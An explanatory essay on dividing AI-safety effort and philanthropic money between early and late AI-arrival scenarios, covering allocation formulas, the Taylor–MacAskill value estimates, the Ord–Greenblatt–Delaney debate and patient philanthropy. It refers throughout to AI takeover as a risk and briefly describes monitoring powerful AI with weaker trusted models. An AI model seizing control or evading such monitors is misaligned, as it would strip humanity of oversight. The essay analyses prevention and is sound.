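Cotton-Barratt's ratios tell a funder where the next unit should go. To divide a whole budget, the funder also has to allow for the fact that each unit it adds makes the next one less valuable. Let p be the probability of a scenario, b the work that others will do for it, and x the work that the funder adds. With logarithmic returns, the funder should choose the amounts x to maximise

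the sum over scenarios of p ln(b + x),

subject to the total budget. One more unit in a scenario is worth p/(b + x). If this is higher for the early scenario than for the late one, the funder gains by moving a unit from late to early, and should go on doing so until the two values are equal or there is nothing left to move. When they are equal, the *total* work in each scenario, including other people's, is proportional to its probability. Ord applies the same rule to research topics. If there is a 50% chance that later work will make a topic unnecessary, it should get half as much total work as an equally important topic without that risk.

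In an example with invented numbers, the early scenario has a probability of 0.2 and the late one 0.8. Others will do 2 units of work for the early scenario and 20 for the late one, and the funder has 10 units to add. Of the total of 32 units, the early scenario should get a fifth, or 6.4, and the late one the remaining 25.6. The funder therefore puts 4.4 units into the early scenario and 5.6 into the late one. It spends 44% of its budget on a scenario with a 20% chance because others will devote only an eleventh of their work to it.

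If others will do 40 units of late work instead, the funder should put 8.4 units into the early scenario and 1.6 into the late one. If others will do 48 or more, it should put its whole budget into the early scenario.

In the original example, the exact split matters less than funding both scenarios. Dividing the budget in proportion to the probabilities, with 2 units early and 8 late, gets about 95% of the greatest possible benefit, and an even split gets more than 99%. Putting everything into the late scenario gets only 75%, even though that scenario is likelier, while putting everything into the early one gets 83%. A funder that can't estimate b very well can therefore still avoid most of the loss by funding both. The proportional split does worse if others do 40 units of late work, when it gets only 79%.

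Work done now for the late scenario may also be less relevant, as in the first 2015 model. If each unit counts for only two thirds as much as a unit for the early scenario, the best split in the original example changes from 4.4 units for the early scenario and 5.6 for the late one to 6.4 and 3.6.

The rule also assumes that other people won't react. In his 2014 essay *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt says this assumption can fail in both directions. New work may convince others that an area is worthwhile, or they may see that the best opportunities have gone and spend their money elsewhere. He expected little reaction in the very short term and perhaps some displacement in the long term. Funders can also react to the same gap without knowing about each other. Suppose two funders have 10 units each and both put 4.4 into the early scenario.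 Together they put in 8.8, but the best joint amount is 6.4, so they should have agreed on 3.2 each.

In January 2026, Forethought questioned the more basic assumption that doubling the work achieves as much before an early deadline as before a late one.

The rule divides a community's total work, so individuals don't have to divide their own time in the same proportions. If a fifth of the work should go to the early scenario, one person in five can work on it full time. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* suggests that people consider their comparative advantage. A student who will be most productive in ten years can contribute more easily if the deadline is late, while an experienced engineer may be more useful if it is early.

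### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warned in the appendix to his report that the results of both models depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption. The table shows how much they depend on it in the example, keeping the budget at 10, the probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8, and others' early work at 2 units.

| Value of one more unit | Best split if others do 20 late (early / late) | Best split if others do 40 late (early / late) |
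|---|---|---|
| The same at every total (linear returns) | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Proportional to 1/√total (square-root returns) | 0 / 10 | 1.1 / 8.9 |
| Proportional to 1/total (logarithmic returns) | 4.4 / 5.6 | 8.4 / 1.6 |
| Proportional to 1/total² | 8.7 / 1.3 | 10 / 0 |

If returns are linear, neglectedness doesn't matter, and all resources should go to the likelier scenario. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about the same amount. Some work on existential risk, such as stockpiling protective equipment, may also have linear returns, at least until suppliers run short.

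Square-root returns are a more serious problem for the argument. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. If the square-root pattern holds for work on existential risk, much of which is new, neglect is a weaker reason to favour the early deadline than the 2015 models imply. The evidence is indirect, though, because a field can gain excellent contributors without making proportionate progress.

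Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case where lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can recognise the best ones. They pursue those first, so total progress approaches a ceiling. For a long time this pattern looks much like logarithmic returns, so a funder may not be able to tell which row of the table applies.

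#### When a little work achieves nothing

The rule fails more badly when people need a minimum amount of work to achieve anything. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* points out that increasing spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million couldn't have made success appreciably more likely, because neither sum would pay to distribute vaccines to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Yet by the logic of neglectedness, the first million dollars should have been extremely valuable, because nobody had spent any money on a vaccine when the disease appeared. The commenter adds that small early efforts are often valuable because they attract later spending, though in this case the later spending was obviously coming.

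Another commenter assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it. An extremely neglected problem may need new institutions before it can use funding, and an early deadline may leave no time to build them.

Suppose early work in the original example has no effect until the total reaches 5 units, and returns are logarithmic from there. Others supply 2, so the funder must spend 3 just to reach the minimum. The split of 4.4 and 5.6 still makes the next unit equally valuable in both scenarios, but it now gives only about three quarters of the benefit of putting everything into the late scenario. With any minimum above about 3.4, this funder does best to abandon the early scenario. Four such funders with 40 units between them would do slightly better to fund both, with 10.4 early and 29.6 late. Funders who face a minimum therefore have a reason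 to pool their money before they decide that an early deadline is hopeless.

Minimums matter less when people are very unsure how high they are. Suppose the work needed to solve a problem follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1,000 researcher-years. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so that about two thirds of the probability lies between 100 and 10,000, returns increase only until the total reaches about 5 researcher-years, where the chance of success is about 1%, and diminish after that. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, returns increase until about 620 researcher-years, where the chance of success is about 24%. So someone who says that early deadlines aren't worth preparing for because a little work won't help has to be either fairly sure how hard the problem is or very pessimistic about solving it in time.

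#### When one project helps in both scenarios

Cotton-Barratt thought that the differences between early and late AI might call for separate projects instead of a single strategy. Whether separate projects are better depends on how much less useful a shared project is in each scenario. When a funder has followed the rule and divided its budget between both scenarios, one more unit of specialised work has the same expected value in either. A unit of shared work that is a fraction s as useful as specialised work in each scenario therefore has 2s times that value, and is the better choice if s is more than one half. The fractions can differ between scenarios, as long as they add up to more than 100%. For example, a shared project that is 90% as useful for the early deadline and 20% as useful for the late one is still the better choice.

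In the original example, spending all 10 units on a shared project that is 60% as useful in each scenario as the project specialised for it gives about 13% more benefit than the best split between specialised projects. At 50%, the shared project gives slightly less benefit than that split, because shared work has diminishing returns too.

The unfinished research agendas that Vladimir_Nesov would leave to future AI systems could be shared projects of this kind. In a reply to his post, Davidmanheim adds that an early form of AGI could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, and that aligning the first might not solve the problem of aligning the second. The same world would then have two deadlines, so their probabilities could add up to more than 1. The rule would still work, but preparing only for the first deadline would leave us unprepared for the second, even if the early forecast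 was right.

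## Does work aimed at an early deadline achieve more?

The rule for dividing a budget assumes that doubling the work does as much good before an early deadline as before a late one. If that is false, the funder also needs to estimate a for each scenario, where a is the good that a doubling does if that deadline is the true one. One more unit is then worth p × a/(b + x), so the total work in each scenario should be proportional to p × a. An early scenario with a probability of 0.2 should get a third of all work if a doubling does twice as much good there as in the late scenario, and a ninth if it does half as much.

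In 2026 several people debated whether a is larger for early or for late AI. They mostly compared the leverage and set aside how likely each date is.

### Why early deadlines might offer more leverage

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collected the main arguments on both sides. In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in more detail for focusing on early deadlines. He thinks that most people, or at least most of the best workers, should do so.

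Both start by arguing that AI safety will be more neglected if the deadline comes early, because fewer people will have worked on it by then. Delaney adds that few people take very fast AI progress seriously yet, which gives those who do unusual influence.

They also think the near future is easier to predict, and therefore easier to prepare for. This applies Ord's point about nearsightedness to the choice of deadline. Greenblatt also expects a psychological benefit, because people think more concretely and with less bias about things that are close.

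Their other main argument is that AI that arrives early is more dangerous. Suppose an early deadline has a 20% chance and would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe, while a late one has an 80% chance and would bring a 5% risk. The early scenario then accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points of total risk, though it is a quarter as likely. Delaney concludes that someone who thinks the overall risk is quite low, and mainly wants to prevent catastrophe, should concentrate on unusually early dates.

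But work can reduce risk more in a safer scenario than in a riskier one. Delaney refers to a logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve on which effort makes the most difference when success and failure are about equally likely. If q is the chance of success, a little more effort raises it by an amount proportional to q(1 − q). For an optimist who expects a 30% risk with early AI and 2% with late AI, the same small effort reduces risk about 11 times as much in the early scenario. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 95% and 50%, it reduces risk about five times as much in the late scenario. The pessimist should therefore prepare for the late scenario, where success is more likely. Greenblatt thinks riskier scenarios offer more leverage, but he says this view depends on how high he thinks the risks are.

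### Does work for an early deadline keep its value if AI comes late?

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. Delaney similarly thinks switching from early to late plans is easier than the reverse, because anyone who learns that the deadline is late also learns they have time to make a new plan.

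How much of its value early-deadline work must keep if AI comes late depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI comes early, and that well-aimed work does twice as much good in that case as it does if AI comes late. Suppose also that if AI comes early, work aimed at the late deadline is only a fifth as useful as work aimed at the early one. Early-deadline work is then the better choice if it is at least 47% as useful as late-deadline work when AI comes late. If well-aimed work does equally well in both scenarios, that threshold rises to 73%. Greenblatt gives no figure for how much value carries over, so his argument is hard to check against these thresholds.

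Some plans for a late deadline also lose a lot when postponed. Delaney makes an exception for community building and other work with many successive stages, which nobody can rush at the end. In another comment, Greenblatt calls longtermist community building (recruiting people who care about the long-run future) "pretty underdone", because flexible people who are determined to do good are very useful. So his advice to focus on early deadlines doesn't mean everyone should stop recruiting.

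In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay, one reader doubted Greenblatt's claim that work for early deadlines does little harm if AI comes late. They thought that Anthropic and other companies use the prospect of early AI to justify building more capable systems. Another reader replied that the companies would build these systems regardless of the justification. The first answered that employees and funders can still decide whether to support the companies. The first reader's objection is a reasonable one to speeding up AI in the name of safety, but it doesn't apply to most safety research or policy work.

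### Delaney's 30th percentile

Delaney argues for preparing for later AI partly because many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Delaney also suggests that the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, so advocates might do better under a later government. Preparing for the best possible futures may also take more time.

He thinks the reasons to focus on early deadlines are somewhat stronger overall, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's deadline distribution, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that the deadline will have arrived. He calls this very simplistic, because in theory a planner should weigh an action's effects across every possible date. The 30th percentile falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March forecast, in about 2033 on Ord's, and in the mid-2040s on the Forecasting Research Institute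 panel's, so two people following this advice could prepare for dates more than 15 years apart.

### How good is the future that people would be saving?

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argued in the Forethought note that the usual case for early deadlines leaves out how good the future would be without an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives.

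They compare three dates for fully automated AI research and development, meaning that AI does all the work of improving AI.

| Scenario | Who probably leads | State of the world by then |
|---|---|---|
| Short: by the end of 2027 | One of the leading US companies of today | Much as now, with little AI use outside software and no binding international agreements on it |
| Medium: by the end of 2035 | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, with a substantial chance of China | Governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better |
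| Long: by the end of 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI is deeply integrated into the economy, and safety researchers have had 20 more years to prepare |

They expect progress after this point to be slower in the later scenarios. AI can improve its own software quickly, while designing better chips takes longer and building more chip factories takes longer still. Progress will probably start early and be very fast if software improvements alone can drive it, but start later and be slower if it also depends on new chips. Slower progress gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI that people still control to work on the problems AI creates.

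The calculation treats the expected value of the future as P × V, where P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V is the expected value of the future if people do avoid one. Raising P by a small amount ΔP adds ΔP × V. Raising V by ΔV, for instance by making a coup less likely, adds P × ΔV. So the same reduction in takeover risk is worth more in scenarios where V is high, and the same increase in V is worth more in scenarios where P is high.

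### Where the 30–50% comes from

To estimate V, Forethought's Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, which are close to the best that humanity could achieve. They then estimate four conditions for reaching one. For each estimate, they assume that there is no AI takeover and that the conditions in the rows above it hold. Each cell lists Taylor's number first, then MacAskill's.

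| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources) in about the next century | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, in that time | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough starting values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
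| People reflect well on their values, and groups with different values manage to compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four together (product) | 0.210 / 0.044 | 0.275 / 0.068 | 0.157 / 0.042 |

A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all four conditions hold, cancels out because it is assumed to be the same in every scenario.

Taylor shows some of the reasoning behind her first row. For 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance and China a 10% chance of gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate every rival. She puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the US has that lead and about 50% if China does. The total risk is therefore 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. For 2035, the chance of a US lead falls to 55% and that of a Chinese lead rises to 30%, but the total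 risk falls to about 20% because the world is better prepared, which cuts the risk under a US lead to 10%. By 2045, China has a 50% chance of the lead, and this outweighs the further drop in risk under a US lead.

Dividing the 2035 product by the 2027 product gives 1.31 for Taylor and 1.56 for MacAskill. They work from rounded products and get 1.29 and 1.54, which they summarise as 30–50% more value in the medium scenario than in the short one. They put the medium scenario's advantage over the long one at 55–90%. The upper end of that range seems to come from an error in Taylor's 2045 product, which she gives as 0.14. Her four estimates multiply to 0.157, so her ratio should be 1.75 instead of 1.93. The products in the table give a range of about 62–75%.

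According to the Forethought note, the long scenario loses value mainly because authoritarian governments have more influence, and the short one mainly because of extreme concentration of power. The first row has a fairly small effect, though. Between 2027 and 2035, the row on good enough values makes the largest difference for both researchers, raising V by 14% for Taylor and 22% for MacAskill. The row on reflection and compromise adds another 10% and 21%. With only the first two rows, the medium scenario would be worth 4–6% more than the short one. Concentration of power still affects the third row, where both researchers consider outcomes in which, for example, 100 people rule instead of 20. MacAskill also thinks good enough values are much less likely to have power if China leads.

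These estimates are a weak basis for a precise ratio. Taylor calls her numbers in the last three rows "illegible guesses", meaning she can't show how she got them, and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the fourth row. They say that if they made the estimates on another day, the short scenario could easily come first. Beforehand, they thought the *long* scenario would probably come out best, and they changed their minds largely because of China. They care more about the general point that V matters than about its size.

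The result also depends on what people value. MacAskill's estimates in the third row are far below Taylor's, partly because he gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values. Someone who mostly wants humanity to survive would care much less about the third and fourth rows. If she counted only the second row, the short scenario would be worth 1–2% more than the medium one, because people would spend fewer years at risk from war and pandemics before much more capable AI could help prevent them.

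### The break-even point

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the medium scenario. To do as much good in the short scenario, she would have to cut it by about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If she could cut it by 2 points in the short scenario, her leverage there would be about 1.3 to 1.5 times her leverage in the medium scenario. She should still choose the medium scenario if she thinks it is more than about 1.5 times as likely as the short one.

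A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is small compared with the other uncertainties. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, from which many AI safety workers and funders come, has grown by 10–25% a year. Over the eight years between the short and medium scenarios, that would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and 6. If the total work on takeover grew equally fast and returns were logarithmic, one more unit of work would matter 2.1 to 6 times as much in the short scenario, provided that in both scenarios the work was equally relevant and a doubling cut the risk by the same amount. Neglectedness would therefore more than make up for the lower value of the future. The experts' disagreement about the probability of the short scenario would also change the answer by much more than a factor of 1.5.

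The Forethought estimates are most useful when the choice is otherwise close. They also give a reason not to compare scenarios only by how much risk someone can remove. A project that prevents an AI takeover but leaves a few people in permanent control of the world may save much less than its supporters think.

### Why workers and funders get different advice

Forethought estimates that people trying to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if the deadline is two to ten years away. People who can do useful direct work immediately should focus on the near end of that range, and funders on the far end, at about 2035.

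Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can start today. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, most people outside the field won't have time to learn enough to help. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that these researchers and policymakers can cut the risk by at least 30–50% more in the short scenario than in the medium one, the margin they need to break even. Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate the actual reduction, so this part of the advice relies on judgement.

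Money is harder to use quickly. The AI safety community will probably be fairly rich in the short scenario, because some of its members and supporters have invested in leading AI companies. But Taylor and MacAskill doubt that it could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before new organisations have had time to start and train staff. If the deadline is later, funders can increase spending gradually and may also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

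Unlike a year of someone's work, money can grow while its owner waits. Suppose a funder's capital grows as fast as the total work on the problem. By the medium deadline, each additional unit of work matters less, but the funder can buy proportionally more units. With logarithmic returns these two effects cancel, so the medium scenario's higher V gives the funder a reason to prefer it. A researcher deciding what to do this year can't offset the diminishing returns in this way unless she spends the year on training or recruiting.

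The difference isn't absolute, since a funder can still pay for urgent projects that need only a little money. Delaney would have people with the same forecast concentrate on different deadlines, with staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs focusing on very early ones and high-school students on later ones. A reader of Ord's essay on LessWrong found it heartening that late deadlines leave something for young people to do. The reader wrote that a college student could give up a career in a desperate attempt to stop dangerous AI, but could do so only once.

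Some other choices depend strongly on when the deadline falls. Forethought notes that investing in the current leading AI companies pays off best if the deadline is early, because in a longer race their share prices may crash or competitors may overtake them. Supporting a candidate for a state legislature makes more sense if the deadline is late, because the politician will need years to reach a more powerful office.

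### Work to improve the future without a takeover

For people who want to make the future better if there is no takeover, Forethought recommends focusing on deadlines more than ten years away. Such work has an effect only if people avoid a takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if the deadline is late. In an invented example, if the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% with an early deadline and 90% with a late one, the same improvement is worth about 29% more with the late deadline.

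They expect less takeover risk later because more people will have worked on the problem, science will have advanced, and AI progress will probably be slower at the critical point. Slower progress matters because many plans for controlling powerful AI use a weaker but more trustworthy model to monitor it. This monitoring is more likely to work if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last.

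Current AI systems could be an exception. Developers first train them on human-written text, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and may make them easier to align than systems that only learned to win games. AI that arrives soon will probably still work this way. Taylor and MacAskill think this reduces the difference between the scenarios but doesn't reverse it.

They are unsure whether people could improve the future more in the later scenarios. Researchers have analysed some of the dangers, such as coups that use AI, in depth only in the last few years, and may find much better ways to prevent them over another decade. But the AI safety community currently has influence through close contacts at the leading companies, and would lose much of it if a government or Chinese developers took the lead. The recommendation to prepare for about 2045 is therefore tentative.

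Greenblatt, who favours early deadlines, says he is most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should go into making the future better and that such work has more leverage later. He currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain. He and Forethought could therefore agree on how well people can prevent a takeover and still recommend different deadlines to most people, because they disagree about how many people should be working to prevent one.

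### Hedging against early AI or betting on it?

Ord uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into early deadlines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. In March 2026 he strongly recommended that governments, civil society and academics do more of this. But he thought that specialists in AI risk were already hedging strongly, and that some might have gone further and bet on early AI, neglecting projects that need five years or more.

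Such projects include founding an organisation, completing a PhD, and rising to a senior job in government. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Like Giving What We Can, the field is a success that Ord picked as an example, so it doesn't show how often long projects succeed.

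According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his July interview, Ord accepts that the chance of AI coming too soon could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but he thinks a project with 10 or 100 times the impact easily makes up for this. On those figures, a long project has to be 1.25 to 2 times as good as its short alternative. If neglectedness doubles the value of direct work today, the long project has to be 2.5 to 4 times as good. A project with ten times the impact is still clearly better, but one with three times the impact might not be. In March Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once the chance of early AI is taken into account.

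Part of Ord's disagreement with Greenblatt is about dates. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. They are forecasting different events, but someone with Greenblatt's numbers would expect a five-year project to lose closer to half its value than to a fifth.

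Ord also thinks people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work useless. Cotton-Barratt guessed in 2015 that the fear of looking foolish led people to neglect early deadlines. Both could have been right when they wrote, because the embarrassing mistake in 2015 was to expect AI too soon, but among specialists in 2026 the embarrassing mistake may be to expect it too late.

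Some opportunities exist only if the deadline is late. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord said that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if only two years were left, but could be the most important thing to do if there were ten. He also thinks mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters. He wants the community to cover every plausible deadline, with each person specialising. He thinks people who can achieve something now should continue, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up.

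Another reader of Ord's essay disputed that specialists hedge well against early AI. The reader thought specialists put too much effort into solving alignment and too little into delaying AI, even though alignment is less likely to succeed the sooner AI arrives. Many other people study problems besides alignment, but the reader had seen practically no reports on those problems that covered how to solve them if AI came soon. The best approach the reader knew of was to pause AI development.

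This objection is compatible with Ord's suspicion, which is mostly about how long projects take rather than which deadline they would help with. A community can prefer projects that finish quickly and still have no good plan for an early deadline. For example, its members might spend six months writing reports that governments would need ten years to act on.

None of these writers has data on how current work is divided between deadlines. Ord says it is hard to know the full portfolio, and Delaney suggests that somebody analyse it. A reader of Delaney's post proposed a table with actions in rows, possible deadlines in columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. People could then compare these estimates with where the effort goes. Whoever filled in the table would have to decide how to count work that helps at several dates, such as training a researcher who is useful in 2028 and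 still working in 2040.

Without such a count, Ord's suspicion that specialists are betting on early AI is only an impression. He bases it on seeing many more pleas for work aimed at very early deadlines than at late ones, but people might be making those pleas because too few others are doing the work.

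## When is it better to invest money and wait?

*Patient philanthropy* means investing money meant for charity so that it can grow, and giving it away much later, perhaps after a century or more. The economist Philip Trammell argued for it in detail in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), concluding that on standard assumptions, patient funders should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

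Some donors have tried investing and waiting. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), a fund that Trammell helped to develop started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with a goal of raising $100 million. Trammell expected the fund to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding.

### Why waiting can do more good

The simplest reason to invest and wait is compound growth. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, calculates that money earning 5% a year after inflation would be worth about 17,000 times as much after 200 years. But the world economy would also have grown, and if the return is one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy grows only sevenfold. This share is the better measure if the fund's aims will cost more in a richer world.

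Later funders may also know more. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project, and a successor would have an 80% chance. MacAskill points out that the donor should then pass the money on, even without any investment return. Waiting can also be better if opportunities may change. If the donor's best project is worth 1, and the successor's is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, the successor's is worth 1.25 on average. If the chance of the better project is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65 and the donor should spend the money now.

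The third reason is patience. Most people value a benefit less just because it comes later, which economists call *pure time preference*. This helps keep interest rates up, because impatient people have to be paid to save. A funder who gives future people the same weight as present people earns that interest without minding the wait. In a survey of effective altruism donors, which Trammell cites in a later paper, 44% of 377 respondents reported no pure time preference.

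### Is the present unusually influential?

Despite these reasons, spending now could be better if money does much more good now than it will later. MacAskill defines the *influentialness* of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He describes two views on which influentialness is exceptionally high now. On the first, humanity is passing through a short period of high extinction risk. On the second, people will soon invent a technology, most likely superintelligent AI, that lets those who control it lock in their values for the rest of history.

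MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If 100 trillion people will ever live, a randomly chosen person has a one in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the person is in that group than if they are not. For a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three. MacAskill thinks people who believe they live at such an influential time are more likely to be mistaken than right, perhaps because current events are so much more vivid than distant ones.

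He also argues that a well-educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on improving the long-run future, because we know more and have better opportunities. If that trend continues, we should pass our money on as well.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds important ambiguities in MacAskill's definition. The arguments are also hard for a funder to apply, because she needs to know only how 2026 compares with the later years in which she could spend her money, not whether it is the most influential year in all of history. MacAskill accepts this, but replies that now is still unlikely to be the best time in the next thousand years. The argument from history is little help in choosing between 2026 and 2046, however, because the European in 1600 had no reason to expect a particular technology to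 settle the matter within decades.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that existential risk is high now and will soon fall. If it won't fall, preventing a catastrophe is worth much less than people assume. If the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, the expected future would be worth only four centuries like this one, because another catastrophe would probably come soon. A lasting high risk would reduce the value of work on existential risk at every date, so it is a stronger reason to choose another cause than to wait.

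### The simplest spending rule

Suppose a single funder pays for all the work on a problem. Spending x in a year produces x^a units of research, where a is between 0 and 1. With a = 0.3, doubling a year's budget produces only 23% more research. Research from different years adds up, unspent capital earns a return of r a year, and the deadline has a constant hazard rate h. The best spending rate follows in four steps.

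1. Research done t years from now is in time with probability exp(−ht), so the funder wants to maximise the sum over all years of exp(−ht) x^a.
2. A dollar invested today becomes exp(rt) dollars after t years. Each of those dollars then buys a x^(a−1) extra units of research, the slope of x^a. Today's dollar is therefore worth exp((r − h)t) × a x^(a−1) if the funder spends it in year t.
3. In the best plan, this value is the same for every year, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. For the value to stay the same, spending has to grow at a rate g = (r − h)/(1 − a). If h is greater than r, g is negative and spending falls each year.
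4. The funder must be able to afford the plan. If it starts by spending a share s of its capital K per year, the total cost in today's money is sK/(r − g). This equals K only if s = r − g.

Substituting g gives the best spending rate:

s = (h − ar)/(1 − a).

This rate is a constant share of the remaining capital. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) gives the same formula for a household with a constant rate of time preference. Here, the hazard rate replaces the rate of time preference.

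The rates below are illustrative and assume a 5% return. The logarithmic column is the limit as a approaches 0.

| Hazard rate per year | Logarithmic returns to each year's spending | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | No best rate | No best rate |
| 3% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 35% |

If the hazard rate equals the investment return, the funder should keep its capital constant by spending exactly what its investments earn, whatever the value of a. It should draw down its capital if the hazard rate is higher than the return, and let it grow if the hazard rate is lower.

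Different forecasts of AI timelines therefore imply different spending rates. With a = 0.3, the 4.5% hazard rate implied by Ord's book example gives a spending rate of about 4%. Kokotajlo's March forecast of an even chance within five years implies a hazard rate of about 14% and a spending rate of about 18%. The expert panel's forecast gives a spending rate of well under 1%. None of these forecasts has a constant hazard rate, so the figures show only how widely the recommended spending rate can vary.

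Small errors in the spending rate reduce expected research only slightly. If the best rate is 12%, a funder that spends 5% still gets about 93% of the maximum expected research, and one that spends 2% gets about 78%.

#### When h is below ar

With a = 0.3 and r = 5%, ar is 1.5%. If the hazard rate is below this, the formula gives a meaningless negative spending rate, because the funder can improve any plan by postponing it. Delaying the whole plan by t years multiplies the funder's capital by exp(rt) and the research it buys by exp(art), but multiplies the chance of being in time by exp(−ht). At a hazard rate of 1%, each century of delay increases expected research by about 65%. But a funder who never spends achieves nothing, so there is no best plan.

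In practice, one of the assumptions would eventually fail. The fund might become too large to keep earning 5%, or its owners might learn something that raised their estimate of the hazard rate. The formula is still a reason to wait for now, but it can't be used to work out how long.

#### What the rule leaves out

In this model, returns diminish within each year, but the thousandth unit of research is worth as much as the first. If later units are worth less, the funder should spend faster than the formula implies, because an early deadline would find it with little research done. If success requires a large amount of preparation, waiting can look better. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a detailed model with an S-shaped success curve and found that, when AGI was likely to come soon, saving was only occasionally better. In one such case,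 the chance of success was low at first but rose steeply once preparation passed a level that funders could reach within a few decades, and other risks to the plan were low.

The formula can also account for changes in influentialness. If a unit of research loses 2% of its value each year, the funder should add two percentage points to h.

### What could happen to the money in the meantime?

*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three ways in which saved money could become worthless: an existential catastrophe, seizure of the money, and *value drift*, where whoever controls the money no longer shares the original aims. Each adds its yearly probability to h. If the deadline has a hazard rate of 3%, and the funder adds 2% for value drift and 1% for seizure, the best spending rate rises from about 2% to more than 6%. Nobody knows these probabilities well. The essay suggests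 starting from the discount rate that investment returns imply for ordinary investors and adjusting it for the ways philanthropists differ.

Donors can reduce the risk of value drift by giving up control of their money. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast with MacAskill and Tom Davidson, discusses irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider letting other people manage much of their giving. This protects the money from later changes in the donor's values, but the new managers' values can drift too, and a strict constitution may prevent them from acting on what they learn.

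A fund's legal structure can't protect it from a change in the law. American foundations must already pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. In 2021, two US senators proposed payout rules for donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people set money aside to give later. These accounts held almost $150 billion at the time. A fund that grows for centuries would be an even more obvious target for such rules.

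Another objection is that the money could have grown just as well after being given away. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in a global share index. They would earn the same return as a patient fund and could choose when to spend the money. This is a good objection to saving money in order to give cash to the poor later. It is weaker for existential risk, because most of the people who benefit can't receive the money, and would have little reason to spend it on prevention if they could. A donor could still give a research group a large reserve and let it decide when to spend.

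Good opportunities can also disappear, because some work can't be done quickly however much is spent. In August 2026, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argued that organisations need time to work out what to do and to gain trust, and that donors need practice before they can give huge sums well. A commenter on the piece adds that growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories also take time. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best spending now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do much of this.

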